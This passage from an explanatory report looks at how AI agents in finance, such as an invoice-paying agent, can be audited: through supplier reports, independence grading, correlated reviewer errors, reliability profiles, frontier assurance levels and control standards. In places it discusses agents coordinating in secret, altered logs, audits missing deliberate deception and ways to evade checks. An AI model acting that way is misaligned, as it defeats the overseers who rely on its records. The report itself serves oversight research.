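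None of these public descriptions mentions tests of model behaviour or a commitment to tell customers about model updates. Neither company lists a SOC 1 report among its credentials. Customers can request the full SOC 2 reports, and an auditor should do so because the security category includes controls over system changes. However, evidence that a supplier approves and tests its own changes does not show whether the invoice agent still handles credit notes correctly afterwards.

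If the company's year ends on 31 December 2026, OpenAI's report also leaves six months uncovered. Under AS 2201, the auditor would ask management about changes at the supplier during that time, but management knows only about the updates the supplier announced. Management can give a better answer if the company regularly runs fingerprint tests on the model, which can reveal unannounced changes.

Adding processing integrity to the reports might help less than expected, because a supplier could meet a sensible version of it by returning a complete answer to every request, even if the answer was wrong. A narrower commitment to keep each dated model version unchanged until the supplier gives notice would be more useful to auditors. A service auditor could test that commitment using the supplier's release records, which customers never see.

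Reports of this kind may soon include more about AI. The AICPA is taking comments on new SOC 2 criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG expects the revision to address AI. A second proposal concerns how suppliers describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

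In October the AICPA also announced a certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a standard for agents. If the vendor of an invoice agent has this certificate, the auditor should check its period and scope as usual, and especially whether the testers used the same model version and tools as the company.

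### Independence in the professional codes

A service auditor's report is of little use if the supplier can influence the auditor. The international code of ethics for accountants requires auditors to have independence of mind, which means that nothing compromises their judgment. It also requires independence in appearance, which means that a reasonable outsider would see no reason to doubt that judgment. For example, an auditor may not own shares in a client. Auditors also may not review their own work, so a firm that set up the invoice agent should not audit it.

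AS 2201 lets external auditors use tests done by the company's staff or by other people, but they must assess the testers' competence and objectivity. They cannot use the tests if either is low. The developers who built the agent may know it better than anyone, but the auditor should not rely on their tests because developers are less objective about it than internal auditors normally are.

Auditor independence rules cover people, money and relationships, but not whether the auditor's software has the same weaknesses as the client's. This omission mattered little when auditors used spreadsheets, but audit firms now use AI models from the same few suppliers as their clients. OpenAI's portal shows PwC alongside Morgan Stanley and JetBlue Airways, presumably as customers.

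An audit firm might use an AI model to review the invoice agent's 3,000 exceptions. If the agent runs on the same model and accepted a haulier's emailed claim that something was "as agreed with your purchasing team", the reviewer will probably accept it too. The firm's review would then largely repeat the agent's judgment, even though the firm has no financial interest in the client and complies with the code.

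Independence rules are already under review for other reasons. Cohn (2026) reports in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* that in August the AICPA was considering how private equity and technology affect them.

### Grading independence on three axes

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that auditors grade their independence instead of declaring it. They use three axes, each with grades from 0 to 3. The evidence axis is the scale for who could have altered a record, from the agent's own account up to records made in protected hardware. The other two concern the auditor:

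| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor | Substrate: what the auditor's AI shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, though the model version differs |
| 2 | A separate firm that the company pays | At most a cloud provider |
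| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No trained component, and the auditor gets the data by a separate route |

An ordinary external auditor gets a 2 for principal because the company under audit pays the fee. A fixed rule such as the three-way match can get a 3 for substrate because it contains no model. It can still share a fault with the agent if both read their data through the same connector. If the connector drops the last page of every long invoice, neither will detect the missing page. A supplier that will not disclose which model it uses gets at most a 1 for substrate.

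The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved clean opinion needs to defeat only one axis. A regulator-appointed auditor who used the agent's own model and accepted the agent's account of events would have grades of 3, 0 and 0, and 0 overall. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same grades when an AI agent does the auditing, and require a named person to sign the opinion.

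The overall grade is the lowest of the three, which they acknowledge is a crude summary. In their calculations, an internal team with a different model and the best evidence (1, 3, 3) outperforms an external firm with middling grades throughout (2, 2, 2), even though the team's overall grade is lower. Readers should therefore look at all three grades.

### How often two reviewers miss the same fault

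The case for the substrate axis rests on a short calculation. Let p_A be the probability that the agent misses a certain fault, p_B the probability that the auditor's AI misses it, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then

probability that both miss = p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)).

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the chance for independent reviewers, and the second adds the effect of correlation. Among 1,000 faulty invoices, the agent misses 100. An independent reviewer would miss 10 of those, but a reviewer would miss 55 if the correlation were 0.5 and all 100 if it were 1.

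Adding reviewers helps less and less. The correction is the same one that applies to repeated runs on one invoice. A group of n reviewers with correlation ρ is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers are worth 1.5, nine are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of them is worth more than two.

This formula describes how reliable the reviewers' average verdict is, but it does not determine how often they all miss the same fault. A correlation of about 0.44 could mean that all the reviewers miss certain faults, or that faults vary in difficulty and reviewers usually miss the hardest ones. If each reviewer misses 10 percent of faults, the share missed by all nine would be up to 4.6 percent in the first case but only 0.9 percent in the second. So if the company sends an invoice to a clerk whenever any reviewer objects, extra reviewers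 may catch more faults than the formula suggests, though they will also raise more false alarms.

### Where the 5.9 percent comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander's best-known figure is for an internal audit team that checks a procurement agent with a second agent from the same model family, using logs that the provider controls. According to their model, this audit finds and reports 5.9 percent of the faults that it could in principle see. The calculation has four steps:

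1. Each agent misses 10 percent of faults.
2. Nine tenths of those misses have a cause that affects both agents.
3. The audit matters only for faults that the first agent missed. The second agent also misses 90.1 percent of these and catches 9.9 percent.
4. The team reports 60 percent of what the second agent catches, and 0.6 × 9.9 percent is 5.9 percent.

Out of 1,000 faults that got past the first agent, the second would catch 99 and the team would report 59.

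This result comes from a model, not from an experiment that injected faults into a real agent and counted how many an audit found. The researchers chose the 10 percent, the nine tenths and the 60 percent themselves. When they varied the last two, the result ranged from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. The model also leaves out any checks that the human auditors do on their own, which would be most of the audit in a competent team.

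The 5.9 percent applies to a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning and to a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. The figure is zero for an altered log and for secret coordination between the agents because, under the model's assumptions, these faults leave no trace in records the provider can rewrite.

The comparison between arrangements is more useful than any single figure. An external firm that used the agent's model family would find and report 8.9 percent of the same two kinds of fault. With different models, a fixed rule for the match and better records, the internal team would find and report at least 51.6 percent for all four kinds. Under less favourable assumptions about those models, that figure falls to 30.6 percent, still more than three times the external firm's result. An audit committee that wants an independent check on an agent should therefore ask which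 model the auditor uses as well as who pays the fee.

### A measured result: nine AI judges

Researchers can measure the correlation between different AI models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct. The task resembles deciding whether a buyer's email amounts to agreeing to a surcharge.

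The errors of the nine judge models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

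Even when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in eleven. The sample that a person checks should therefore still include surcharges that all nine models approved.

These were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and people also disagreed on many of the sentence pairs. Newer models would probably make fewer errors on a clear email, but that alone would not make their remaining errors independent. Because the judges came from seven families, Kohli's result also means that switching suppliers reduces shared errors but does not remove them. The safer second opinions are still the fixed rule for clean invoices and a person who checks a sample of the exceptions.

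### AI agents as auditors

An AI auditor must be competent as well as independent. In *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, Muth and Margraf (2026) tested how well AI agents audit using IT-Grundschutz, the security standard of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The office publishes a complete worked example for a fictional manufacturer, RecPlast, so the researchers could compare the agents' answers with those of experts.

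The system had five agents, which listed the company's IT equipment, worked out how much protection each item needed, selected the relevant parts of the standard and checked whether RecPlast met them. For this last step the experts had classified 3,497 requirements. The answers of two of the tested models show how far the agents were from agreeing with them:

| Is the requirement met? | Experts | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
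|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2,854 | 1,212 | 249 |
| No | 97 | 1,634 | 2,143 |
| Partially | 166 | 389 | 709 |
| Dispensable | 380 | 262 | 396 |

The best model, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts on 32 percent of the requirements. Answering "yes" every time would have agreed with them on 82 percent. At least 1,537 of GPT-4.1's "no" answers were wrong. At ten minutes each, checking those answers would take a person more than 250 hours.

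Muth and Margraf conclude that the models could find relevant passages but could not distinguish a mention of a security measure from proof that the company had carried it out. The agents may have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed with the experts, since the experts' answers describe a largely compliant company, and its documents may not prove every "yes". A human auditor who finds a backup policy but no record of a backup should not answer "yes" either.

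The agents did better at gathering material. Claude 4.5 Haiku found the most, 57 percent of the equipment and other items on the experts' list. It reproduced 102 of the experts' 137 matches between items and parts of the standard, but also made 162 wrong ones. A human auditor can quickly delete a wrong suggestion, but may never notice a missing server. The researchers recommend using such a system as an "intelligent pre-processor" for a human auditor.

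All the models in the test were small or old by the end of 2026, and the researchers tried only one design on one fictional company, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The method is more useful, because an audit firm can run its own AI tools on RecPlast, or on past audits with known results, before relying on them.

Few audit firms seem to monitor systematically how their automated tools affect audit quality. A 2025 FRC review found that none of the six largest British firms did so formally, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander. In a new practice aid, the AICPA warns that AI can distort evidence and auditors' judgment unless firms strengthen their controls and supervision, as Bacudo (2026) reported in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*.

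### Whether auditors have the skills

AS 2201 requires auditors to be competent as well as independent. Competence to audit an agent includes skills that many IT auditors have not needed before, such as measuring run-to-run variation, writing realistic test cases and recognising when 300 runs provide only as much evidence as 71 independent tests.

ISACA updated its IT audit framework in 2026 for the first time since 2020. Holders of its main qualification, Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA), must follow the framework, according to ISACA's *ITAF updates reflect evolving emerging technology landscape*. ISACA's *The Future of IT Audit* (2026) says audit teams need stronger data literacy, and its webinar *ITAF 5* (2026) says they also need to be able to evaluate AI-driven outcomes. KPMG lists the audit team's competence among the AI questions that service auditors now face.

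ISACA also offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold a qualification such as CISA. A credential like this is reasonable evidence that an auditor knows the subject, but weaker evidence that they would notice an unjustified surcharge among 59 genuine ones.

Audit firms could measure that directly, the way a company tests its managers with planted errors. A firm might give each auditor 100 past payments by an agent, ten of them with known faults, and count both the faults found and the correct payments wrongly queried. The second count is needed because an auditor who queried all 100 payments would find every fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask for the audit report to include both figures wherever someone has measured them. A firm could also compare its staff with its AI tools by testing both on the same payments.

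## What an audit can conclude and for how long

After testing, the auditor has to write a conclusion. Its readers need to know what it covers, how sure the auditor is and when it goes out of date. Auditors have standard wording for this, but it suits the coded matching rule better than the invoice agent.

### The form of an audit opinion

An opinion on internal control might read: "Example Ltd had effective internal control over financial reporting, in all material respects, as of 31 December 2026, based on COSO's criteria." The PCAOB's *AS 2201 ARM Amendment* requires each element of that sentence, and each one limits the claim.

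"In all material respects" allows for small failures, such as a few overpaid invoices. The date limits the claim to a single day. The criteria are the framework the auditor uses to judge the controls, and the PCAOB requires the auditor to use the same framework that management uses for its own evaluation.

Without agreed criteria, two auditors can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found it unfair because its false alarm rates differed between Black and white defendants. The developer replied that the software was fair by a different standard, calibration across groups.

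The auditor's opinion offers reasonable assurance. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the auditor obtains this assurance by reducing the risk of a wrong opinion to an appropriately low level, but the standard doesn't define that level as a percentage. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the audit.

An opinion on the accounts covers more time, because under the PCAOB's *AS 3101* it covers both the company's financial position on the balance sheet date and its results for the whole period up to then. If the invoice agent worked badly from March to May and well from June onwards, the company's internal control could still be effective on 31 December. But the auditor would have to examine the spring payments more closely because they are part of the year's results.

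Neither opinion covers January. This matters more for the agent than for the coded rule, because the agent's supplier could replace the model overnight.

### Why "operated effectively" is hard to say of an agent

Before giving an overall opinion, the auditor decides whether each important control operated effectively. For the coded rule, any payment that breaks one of the four conditions is a deviation, so the auditor knows exactly what to count.

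Suppose the agent's instructions tell it to "handle supplier invoices and related correspondence". A supplier offers 2 percent off an 8,000-euro invoice for payment within ten days, and the agent accepts. The company saves 160 euros but pays three weeks early, in a month when it is short of cash. No rule covers discounts, so the auditor cannot say whether accepting this one was a deviation. The auditor also cannot list every other kind of decision the instructions allow. Somebody has to define the task more narrowly before the conclusion "operated effectively" has a definite meaning.

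An overall success rate would not solve this. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, because a single score hides how an agent fails. Results also depend heavily on the type of task. According to Princeton's *Key Findings*, an agent reliable at open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service, and the reverse also happens.

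The auditor's conclusion also has to be about a specific deployment, because the same model can be harmless in one installation and dangerous in another. A test copy of the invoice agent with read-only access cannot lose money, however badly it reasons, but the live copy can. MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium, made this point in its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), addressed to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. It asked for assurance that covers the model together with its tools, controls and workflow, for a stated version and period.

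### The Agent Reliability Profile

MLCommons has a working group on financial services that includes several banks. One of its chairs, the former American bank regulator Michael Hsu, is the lead author of a working draft from September 2026 that sets out how to make such a limited claim. Hsu and colleagues call the document an Agent Reliability Profile. In it, a company claims that one deployment works reliably within four limits:

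- its autonomy tier, meaning how much it does without a person;
- its operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the setting in which a system is meant to work, including the task, data, customers and jurisdiction;
- the actions it may take and the actions it may not;
- its control envelope, meaning the controls around it.

Tests can disprove each part. The claim about the domain is false if the agent carries on with work outside that domain. The claim about actions is false if the agent's permissions allow an action that is not on the list. The claim about controls is false if the company has documented a control but never switched it on.

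The draft has five autonomy tiers. The invoice examples here are illustrations.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over if it cannot continue | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests | Nobody needs to, since a person does the work | Lists price differences for a clerk |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person requests | The person | Drafts one email to a supplier |
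| T2 | Works through several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person | Prepares each payment for a clerk to approve |
| T3 | Handles the whole task, but asks for help when uncertain or when a defined hazard arises | A person, after a handover | Pays matching invoices and passes disputed ones to a clerk |
| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by going into a tested safe state | Decides every invoice itself and stops all payments if the order database fails |

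A deployment gets the status U, for "unprofiled", if nobody has specified its limits or fallback. The company then has to fix the problem, suspend the agent or document that it accepts a high risk.

The invoice agent is at T3 because it pays most invoices on its own and passes some to a person. A higher tier is not always more dangerous. Hsu and colleagues note that a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable.

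The tier also has to be read together with the permitted actions. The draft sorts these actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo, with reading data first, moving funds ninth and creating other agents last. By this measure alone, an agent that reads records with no supervision is less risky than an assistant that drafts bank transfers for one-click approval.

The draft lists 55 possible controls for the control envelope, such as payment caps and a tested kill switch. The company records which ones it has, and at the higher assurance levels someone tests whether they work. The company and its regulators decide whether the controls are sufficient. An auditor has to go further and test the design of the controls.

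A Profile also contains floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere cannot offset. If one floor for the invoice agent is "no payment to an unapproved account", a single such payment in testing blocks the Profile, even if the agent handled every surcharge correctly.

### Three levels of assurance and the minimum rule

Profiles have the same format at every level of assurance, but the evidence behind them differs. At Level 1, the company compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent. At Level 2, the company tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. (A separate label marks agents that an assessor has tested in a shared environment, so that readers can compare one institution's agent with another's.)

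Each of the four parts gets its own level, and the headline level is the lowest:

headline level = min(tier, domain, actions, controls).

Suppose an outside firm has tested the invoice agent's permissions and controls (level 3 for each), the company has tested how the agent handles its domain (level 2), and the only evidence for the autonomy tier is a policy document (level 1). The headline level is the lowest of the four, which is 1. Without this rule, the company could advertise the agent as independently verified although nobody had checked whether its handovers to people worked.

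The level shows who did the testing, but not how much they did. The draft leaves the number of runs to each test plan and lists the right number as an open research question. One Level 2 Profile could therefore be based on 20 test invoices and another on 2,000. An auditor should check the sample size before relying on either.

### When a Profile stops being valid

In both of the draft's worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts, the claim lasts for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. Changes that would ordinarily void a Profile include:

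- a new domain;
- a more consequential class of action;
- the removal of a critical control;
- new routes by which agents can delegate work to each other;
- a change to the model or the software around it that could alter the behaviour the tests measured.

Smaller changes may need only a partial retest, and some need none. Hsu and colleagues have not settled which changes need how much retesting. They also mention a stricter alternative, in which a Profile expires automatically after a set number of days unless someone renews it with fresh evidence.

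A short Profile for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment | Accounts-payable agent in the live accounting system, with dated versions of the model, instructions and tools |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Autonomy tier | T3: pays up to 10,000 euros alone and passes larger or unresolved invoices to a person |
| Domain | Euro invoices from approved suppliers, with a purchase order and a goods receipt |
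| Permitted actions | Read orders, receipts and emails; save notes; write to suppliers about open invoices; release payments |
| Prohibited actions | Change bank details or permissions; create other agents; pay without an order |
| Controls | Payment limit, weekly cap and approved-account list in the bank interface; log on a separate system |
| Floors | No payment to an unapproved account; no more than one error in 78 surcharge cases |
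| Out of scope | Credit notes, foreign currencies, bills without an order |
| Assurance | Tier Level 1; domain, actions and controls Level 2; headline Level 1 |
| Valid | 1 to 31 December 2026, or until a material change |

On 14 December, with two clerks on leave, someone redirects the mailbox for electricity and telephone bills to the agent, which starts paying them. The bills come from approved suppliers but have no purchase order or goods receipt for the agent to match them against. The model, tools and permissions haven't changed, so an access review would find nothing new. But the agent is now working outside its domain, and the Profile is void. The claim would have held if the agent had recognised that the bills were outside its task and passed them to a clerk.

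The auditor could find this with one ledger query for payments by the agent that have no order number. The test results from early December still support a conclusion about the payments made before the 14th. But the company needs a new Profile for the opinion as of 31 December. It can either send the bills back to a clerk and retest the agent, or add the bills to the domain and test the agent on them too.

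A model update could void the Profile without anyone knowing, so a list of voiding events is useful only to the extent that the company can detect them.

In the draft's own payments example, a bank gives its agent much less freedom than the invoice agent has. The agent works on payment exceptions at T2. It may read, analyse, draft and write internal records, but may not move funds or contact anyone outside the bank. When the vendor releases a new model version, the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent.

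### What the draft leaves open

Hsu and colleagues are still asking for comments on their proposed Agent Reliability Profile. They report no trials on real deployments, and no pilot results appear to have been published by early December 2026. Their plan has five phases. The first is to agree on vocabulary, tested by whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. Companies would then compile Level 1 Profiles, but Hsu and colleagues would abandon that effort if the Profiles cost too much or did not help anyone make decisions.

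Level 3 depends on rules about who may act as an assessor and how to handle conflicts of interest, and those rules do not exist yet. Until they do, most Profiles would be self-assessments by companies that have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. The draft also covers only operational reliability, so a valid Profile does not show that the agent is secure against hackers or complies with privacy law.

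Scale is another difficulty. BNY, one of the banks in the draft, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a shared platform, and nobody could test each agent every month. Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest a Profile for the platform, covering limits that every agent on it inherits, such as a maximum autonomy tier. This greatly reduces testing, but one failure of those limits would void the Profiles of all the agents that depend on them.

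### Assurance levels for AI companies

The company that supplies the model raises the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. These audits would examine a company's safety and security as a whole, including models it uses only internally. The last column gives the researchers' view as of January 2026.

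| Level | Duration | What the auditors do | What they still take on trust | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test one system through its API, read selected documents, interview key staff | Most of what the company tells them | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Repeat some of the company's own tests, read decision records, interview staff across departments | That unsampled areas are similar and the company is not deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
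| AAL-3, high | Several years | Examine any model, system or decision, with extensive continuous monitoring | That nobody has compromised the monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verify hardware and tamper-evident logs, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

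The dates for the two highest levels assumed that major investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed, but it was a forecast of when the methods would be ready, not of when an audit would be completed. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentioned plans for audit pilots at AVERI, the think tank behind the proposal.

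Audits at the lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can find mistakes and sloppy practice but are less likely to detect deliberate deception. Anyone used to financial audits could easily overestimate them, because the PCAOB's reasonable assurance covers material misstatements caused by fraud as well as error. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at AAL-1 would not count as an audit in some other fields.

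For the invoice agent's owner, the most useful part of an AAL-2 audit would be a check that the supplier serves its customers the same model the auditors examined.

Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. They propose "live certification", which would be flagged or downgraded after a material change until a review is complete. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the API's behaviour continuously. There is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to require a new certificate.

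### Continuous auditing

Auditors were testing systems continuously long before AI agents existed. In the late 1980s, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories built software to audit the telephone company's billing. Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described it in 1991. The software collected figures from billing reports, compared them with expected values and alerted the auditors to large differences. Because so many records were held only in computers, an error could affect many bills before a yearly audit found it.

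Management can monitor its systems with the same kind of software that auditors use, but it does so to find and correct errors. Auditors run their own tests to reach an independent conclusion, including on whether management's monitoring works.

The invoice agent handles about 154 invoices per working day, of which about 12 are exceptions. Each day the auditor could:

- run the coded rule over all of the previous day's payments;
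- redo a few exceptions, chosen at random;
- compare the number of payments in the ledger, the agent's log and the bank's records;
- compare the instructions, tools and permissions with the approved versions;
- read any notes the agent has added to its memory.

Software can do most of this, so the auditor's time goes mainly to checking exceptions. Suppose a model update makes the agent get 10 percent of them wrong. An auditor who checks one exception a day has a 65 percent chance of finding an error within ten working days, and one who checks three a day has a 96 percent chance. If each check takes 15 minutes, one a day takes 65 hours a year and three a day take 195, compared with about 15 hours for a single sample of 59.

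Daily testing finds faults early, but it provides less evidence about any one month than the yearly total suggests. Testing three exceptions a day covers 780 a year, but only about 66 in December. If all 66 are right, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the December error rate is below about 4.4 percent. With one exception a day, that limit would be about 13 percent, which is too high for most purposes, and the auditor would need an extra sample near year-end.

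Automated tests can also fail without the auditor noticing. Vadlamani and colleagues warn that filtering live data to fit the scope of an audit adds another source of error. If the auditor's software finds the agent's payments by account name and the company gives the agent a second account, the tests will miss payments from the new account and still show clean results.

Continuous auditing of AI companies is still mostly a plan. Brundage and colleagues include a limited form of it at AAL-2 and extensive monitoring only from AAL-3. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost 300,000 to 600,000 dollars and an AAL-2 audit a million or more. Audits with continuous access, at AAL-3 or AAL-4, could cost several million dollars a year.

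### When the auditor becomes part of the control

Daily results are useful to management too. If the auditor reports a wrong surcharge at nine, accounts payable may recover the money by noon. After a few months, though, the staff may stop checking surcharges themselves because the auditor always finds the mistakes.

Internal auditors can take on this role openly. The PCAOB counts internal audit's activities among the controls that monitor other controls, so the external auditor can test the daily checks like any other control. Someone else then needs to review those checks, because internal auditors cannot give an independent opinion on their own work.

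The problem is more serious for an external auditor. Under AS 1000, management is responsible for establishing and maintaining internal control. If the company depends on the external auditor's alerts to catch wrong payments, the auditor is running a control that its own opinion covers.

The auditor can reduce this risk by testing payments only after the agent has made them and having no power to block any. The auditor can also ask whether more wrong payments would go uncorrected if the daily tests stopped for a month. If so, the company is relying on the auditor.

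The auditor can measure this reliance by holding back each finding for a few days to see whether the company's own checks catch the error first. Suppose the auditor finds 12 wrong surcharges in a quarter. If the company catches 10 of them before the auditor reports them, its monitoring works fairly well. If it catches only one, the auditor should report a deficiency in the monitoring, even if accounts payable later recovers the money from all 12.

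## What professional standards now say and what would have to change

Most of what professional bodies have written specifically about AI agents is non-binding guidance. The standards that bind auditors mostly predate agents and cover them only through general rules on automated controls, evidence and suppliers. Suppose the company kept no record of which model version its invoice agent used in the spring. The auditor can report a deficiency if this gap could let a material error through, but no binding standard lists what the record should have contained.

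### COSO's guidance on generative AI

In its February 2026 guidance, COSO keeps the five components of its 2013 framework (control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring) and their 17 principles, and explains how the principles apply to generative AI. For example, Principle 3 covers structure, authority and responsibility, so COSO wants each AI tool to have a named owner with the authority to change it.

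COSO then sorts AI systems by what they do, into eight capability types:

- extracting data from documents;
- cleaning and combining data;
- processing and reconciling transactions;
- coordinating workflows and carrying out tasks autonomously;
- making judgments and forecasts;
- monitoring for anomalies;
- retrieving and summarising information;
- working with people through chat.

Each type has a one-page profile with typical risks, controls under all five components, sample metrics and documents an auditor could ask for. The invoice agent belongs to at least three types because it extracts figures from invoices, matches them to orders (one of COSO's examples of transaction processing) and chooses its own steps.

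The workflow type is the one meant for agents, which COSO describes as performing multi-step tasks with minimal human input. But most of the controls in its profile concern routing, meaning which task goes to which person or queue. They suit software with written routing rules better than the invoice agent:

| What COSO asks for | Software with routing rules | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate routing changes before release | Old cases show what the new rule does | Old cases have to be run several times, since results vary |
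| Have several people approve configuration changes | Covers every change to the routing | Misses the agent's own notes and the supplier's updates |
| Document the expected routing | A complete flow chart is possible | Only a few fixed points are possible, such as checking the receipt before paying |
| Show the reason for each decision | The software displays the rule it applied | The agent writes an explanation, which may be wrong |
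| Audit outcomes and study overrides | Works | Works |

The profile has no controls for which tools an agent may call, how much it may spend or how someone can stop it. COSO's requirements for autonomous workflows therefore mainly govern routing rules. The profile for transaction processing is more useful for the invoice agent because it includes locked configurations, review queues for exceptions and periodic manual re-performance. Elsewhere, COSO warns that agents increase fraud risk through excessive agency and insecure interfaces, but it leaves the choice of controls to the company.

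Under that profile, a system may also post a transaction by itself only if its confidence score for the transaction exceeds a validated threshold. Validating the threshold takes work because a language model can write "99 percent confident" without being right 99 percent of the time. If 60 of 1,000 surcharge payments with that score turn out to be wrong, the threshold lets through six times as many errors as the score implies.

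COSO also asks companies to decide first whether they need generative AI, because deterministic automation is sometimes more reliable. For the 37,000 clean invoices, the coded rule is the better choice.

Listed American companies must evaluate their internal control against a recognised framework such as COSO's, but COSO's guidance on generative AI is only an aid to applying that framework. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises companies not to treat the guidance as a "prescriptive rulebook". An auditor cannot find a company's controls ineffective merely because it lacks the prompt library the guidance recommends. But if nobody approves changes to the agent's instructions, the auditor can cite Principle 11 of the framework, which covers general controls over technology.

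### Standards that bind auditors

Auditors of American listed companies have to follow the PCAOB's standards. One of these, AS 2201, has no separate rules for AI agents, so the auditor has to apply paragraphs written for ordinary automated controls to the invoice agent.

One recent PCAOB change affects the agent's work. It applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 and covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and gives to its auditor, such as a supplier's emailed invoice. The auditor must understand how the company received, stored and processed the information, and then test either that process or the controls over it. If the agent manages the mailbox, the auditor should check that the agent cannot edit or delete the emails that justify its payments.

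*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* reports that the PCAOB has stressed the need for people to keep supervising generative AI's output. This applies to auditors' own use of AI and does not cover how they should test a client's agent.

In many other countries, auditors follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The ISAs also distinguish manual from automated controls. Partly because of new technology, the IAASB has been jointly revising its standards on audit evidence and responses to risk. Rules on controls whose output varies would fit naturally in this project.

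The AICPA sets the standards for most audits of unlisted American companies. Its practice aid on AI is only advice, but its revised SOC 2 criteria will matter more because service auditors will have to use them once they are final.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes Global Internal Audit Standards, which its members must follow, and Topical Requirements, which set the minimum that an internal audit of a particular subject must cover. The Topical Requirement on third parties took effect in September 2026, so an internal audit of a company's dealings with its model supplier must cover how the company chooses, contracts with and monitors the supplier. The IIA's AI Auditing Framework is non-mandatory guidance.

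The IIA is also one of COSO's five sponsors. When COSO released its AI guidance, the IIA's president, Anthony Pugliese, said that many organisations were still working out how to manage AI's risks (Lamb, 2026, *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance*).

ISACA says the fifth edition of its IT audit framework brings AI governance, data analytics and continuous assurance into the scope of IT audit and raises expectations for the oversight of automated systems. It has also updated its sampling guideline to reflect methods that rely more on data and technology. But guidelines only explain how to meet the standards. An ISACA member who ignored good advice and tested an AI agent only once, as if it were a coded rule, might not be violating a specific requirement.

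### Certificates and lists of controls

To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI, a company has to assess its AI risks, assign responsibilities and decide which of the standard's 38 controls apply to it. One control covers event logs, which the company should keep at least while an AI system is in use. The certificate covers how the company manages AI and doesn't show that an agent is accurate.

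ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. It covers their impartiality, but as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, it does not address whether the certifier's AI tools share a model with the system under review or whether anyone could have altered the logs.

NIST's work is closer to a checklist for agents. Its catalogue SP 800-53 contains hundreds of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies must use and other organisations can choose to use. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. For the invoice agent, an overlay could turn a general control such as least privilege into specific settings for tools and tokens. But the overlays cover security, so an agent can meet all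 their requirements and still misread a credit note.

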